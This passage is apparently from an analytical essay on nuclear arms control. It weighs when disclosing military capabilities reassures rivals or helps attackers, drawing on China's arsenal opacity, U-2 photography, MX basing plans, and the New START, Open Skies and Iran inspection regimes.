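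Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it could replace the capability and how easily the enemy could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States reportedly had a programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command. Hiding it made sense because the capability was unusual and the Soviets could have cheaply fixed the weakness it exploited. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying. This was less risky because the interception method was not unique and Soviet air defence was likely to resist an expensive overhaul. A government can also reveal what a weapon does and lie about how it works, as the United States apparently did with stealth aircraft.

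In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a secret military capability when they may be able to duplicate it and the enemy may struggle to respond. Scholars had mostly thought that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities.

A leak can affect stability quite differently from how it affects the state that owns the secret. While the Soviets overestimated how well their submarines could hide, they had less reason to strike first out of fear, but the Americans had more reason to think a first strike might work. After a spy ring told Moscow the truth, the Soviets had good grounds for fear until they could build quieter submarines. Those submarines then made Soviet retaliation more certain than before. The leak was a serious loss for the US Navy, but by Schelling's reasoning it may eventually have made both countries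 safer.

### China's case for opacity

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. It has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and its officials say that being open about intentions matters more than being open about numbers. They also argue that a weaker state can't safely be as open about its forces as a stronger one.

The total size of a small force is useful to an attacker because an attacker that knows it can tell when it has found every missile. Suppose an attacker has found 20 Chinese missiles and is confident of destroying them. If inspectors have certified that China has exactly 20, the attacker expects almost no retaliation. If the attacker instead sees a one-in-ten chance that five more are hidden in a tunnel, the risk of retaliation could be close to 10 per cent. Weisiger also considers it harder to combine monitoring with security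 when forces are relatively small.

New nuclear powers seem to agree. *How Much Is Enough?*, by Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda, finds that they overwhelmingly prefer opacity to demonstrating what they have. But opacity can fail if a rival underestimates what a state has. In May 1998, after India's nuclear tests, leaders of its governing party talked as though India had the only bomb in South Asia. Pakistan tested its own later that month.

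The United States objects that secrecy about a growing arsenal makes other countries plan for the worst, and that nobody can verify a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The objection became stronger in 2021, when researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in northern China. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to double its force from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. The United States then cited China's expansion as a reason for letting New START expire. Opacity may therefore have made China somewhat less secure, although Washington would probably have objected to the expansion even if China had announced every warhead.

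As China's arsenal grows, China has less reason to hide how many missiles it has, but it still has a reason to hide where they are. Suppose it had 300 silos and only 100 missiles to put in them. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need 600 warheads, but only 200 if it knew which silos were full. China could announce the total without saying which silos were full. The Carter administration planned something similar for the American MX missile, with 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters. The shelters would have had roof openings so that Soviet satellites could occasionally count the missiles. The United States never built the shelters, but the plan shows that a state can prove how many missiles it has without revealing where they are.

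### What reassures and what threatens

Information about how many weapons a state has, whether it is keeping to a limit and what its forces are doing now mostly affects what its rival fears, so it tends to prevent mistakes and worst-case planning. Knowing exactly where the weapons are and how to disable them mostly changes what an attack would achieve. This kind of information reduces the chance that the weapons survive to retaliate, or makes their owner fear that it does.

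It is not always clear whether a disclosure will reassure a rival or tempt it to attack. News that a state's bombers are on the ground is reassuring if the state has no plans to use them, but it may tempt a rival to strike if they are there because a storm has damaged them. The age of the information also matters, since a six-month-old list of submarines and their home ports helps a rival count them but doesn't show where they are today. Confirming a silo's position reveals little, because satellites have already found it.

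American photographs of the Soviet Union in the 1950s and early 1960s are the hardest case because the same pictures served for both reassurance and targeting. They ended the scares about a bomber gap and a missile gap, but they also went to the officers choosing targets, who had asked for many of the U-2 flights. By 1960 the analyst Andrew Marshall, who had seen the intelligence, was describing Soviet bombers as "sitting ducks" because their crews needed six to eight hours just to load them. No treaty could have allowed one use and prevented the other, since both required only a sharp picture of an airfield.

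Negotiators have sometimes made it possible to verify compliance without exposing military secrets by restricting what inspectors see. Under New START, the host country could cover a missile's re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without studying their design. A neutral organisation can also carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that both sides must trust such an organisation to keep their secrets, which is difficult after the CIA's infiltration of inspections in Iraq. They also warn that demanding more transparency than an agreement needs can wreck it.

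Technologies with civilian uses make the separation harder. If the civilian and military versions look alike, inspectors need to get closer. If the technology is also common throughout a country's armed forces and industry, close inspection exposes many other secrets. Uranium enrichment has only the first problem. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspecting it reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors might steal its industrial secrets, but it eventually accepted inspections of its civilian nuclear plants.

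Anti-satellite weapons have both problems, and the superpowers failed to limit them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle. Close inspection might have settled such arguments, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors would gain could create an unacceptable risk. These weapons matter for nuclear stability because both countries rely on satellites to warn them of an attack.

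The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed the same logic. Coe and Vaynman observe that it let inspectors closely monitor enrichment plants and reactors, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Access to the bases might have given the United States useful targets, whereas access to the civilian plants seemed to pose little risk. In June 2025, however, Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that international inspectors had been visiting for years. The plants' locations had long been public, so the attackers didn't need the inspectors to find them. But the case shows a weakness in the distinction between the two kinds of site, because a report on compliance also describes a target when an enemy wants to destroy the inspected site.

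Open Skies and New START largely avoided this danger. Open Skies gave the host three days' notice of a flight, which left time to move mobile missiles, and New START inspectors visited bases rather than submarines at sea. The trade-off is therefore a good reason to design inspections carefully, but it does little to justify abandoning these two agreements. Ending them cut off reassuring information about numbers and activity, while the sensors that could help an attacker find weapons have kept improving.
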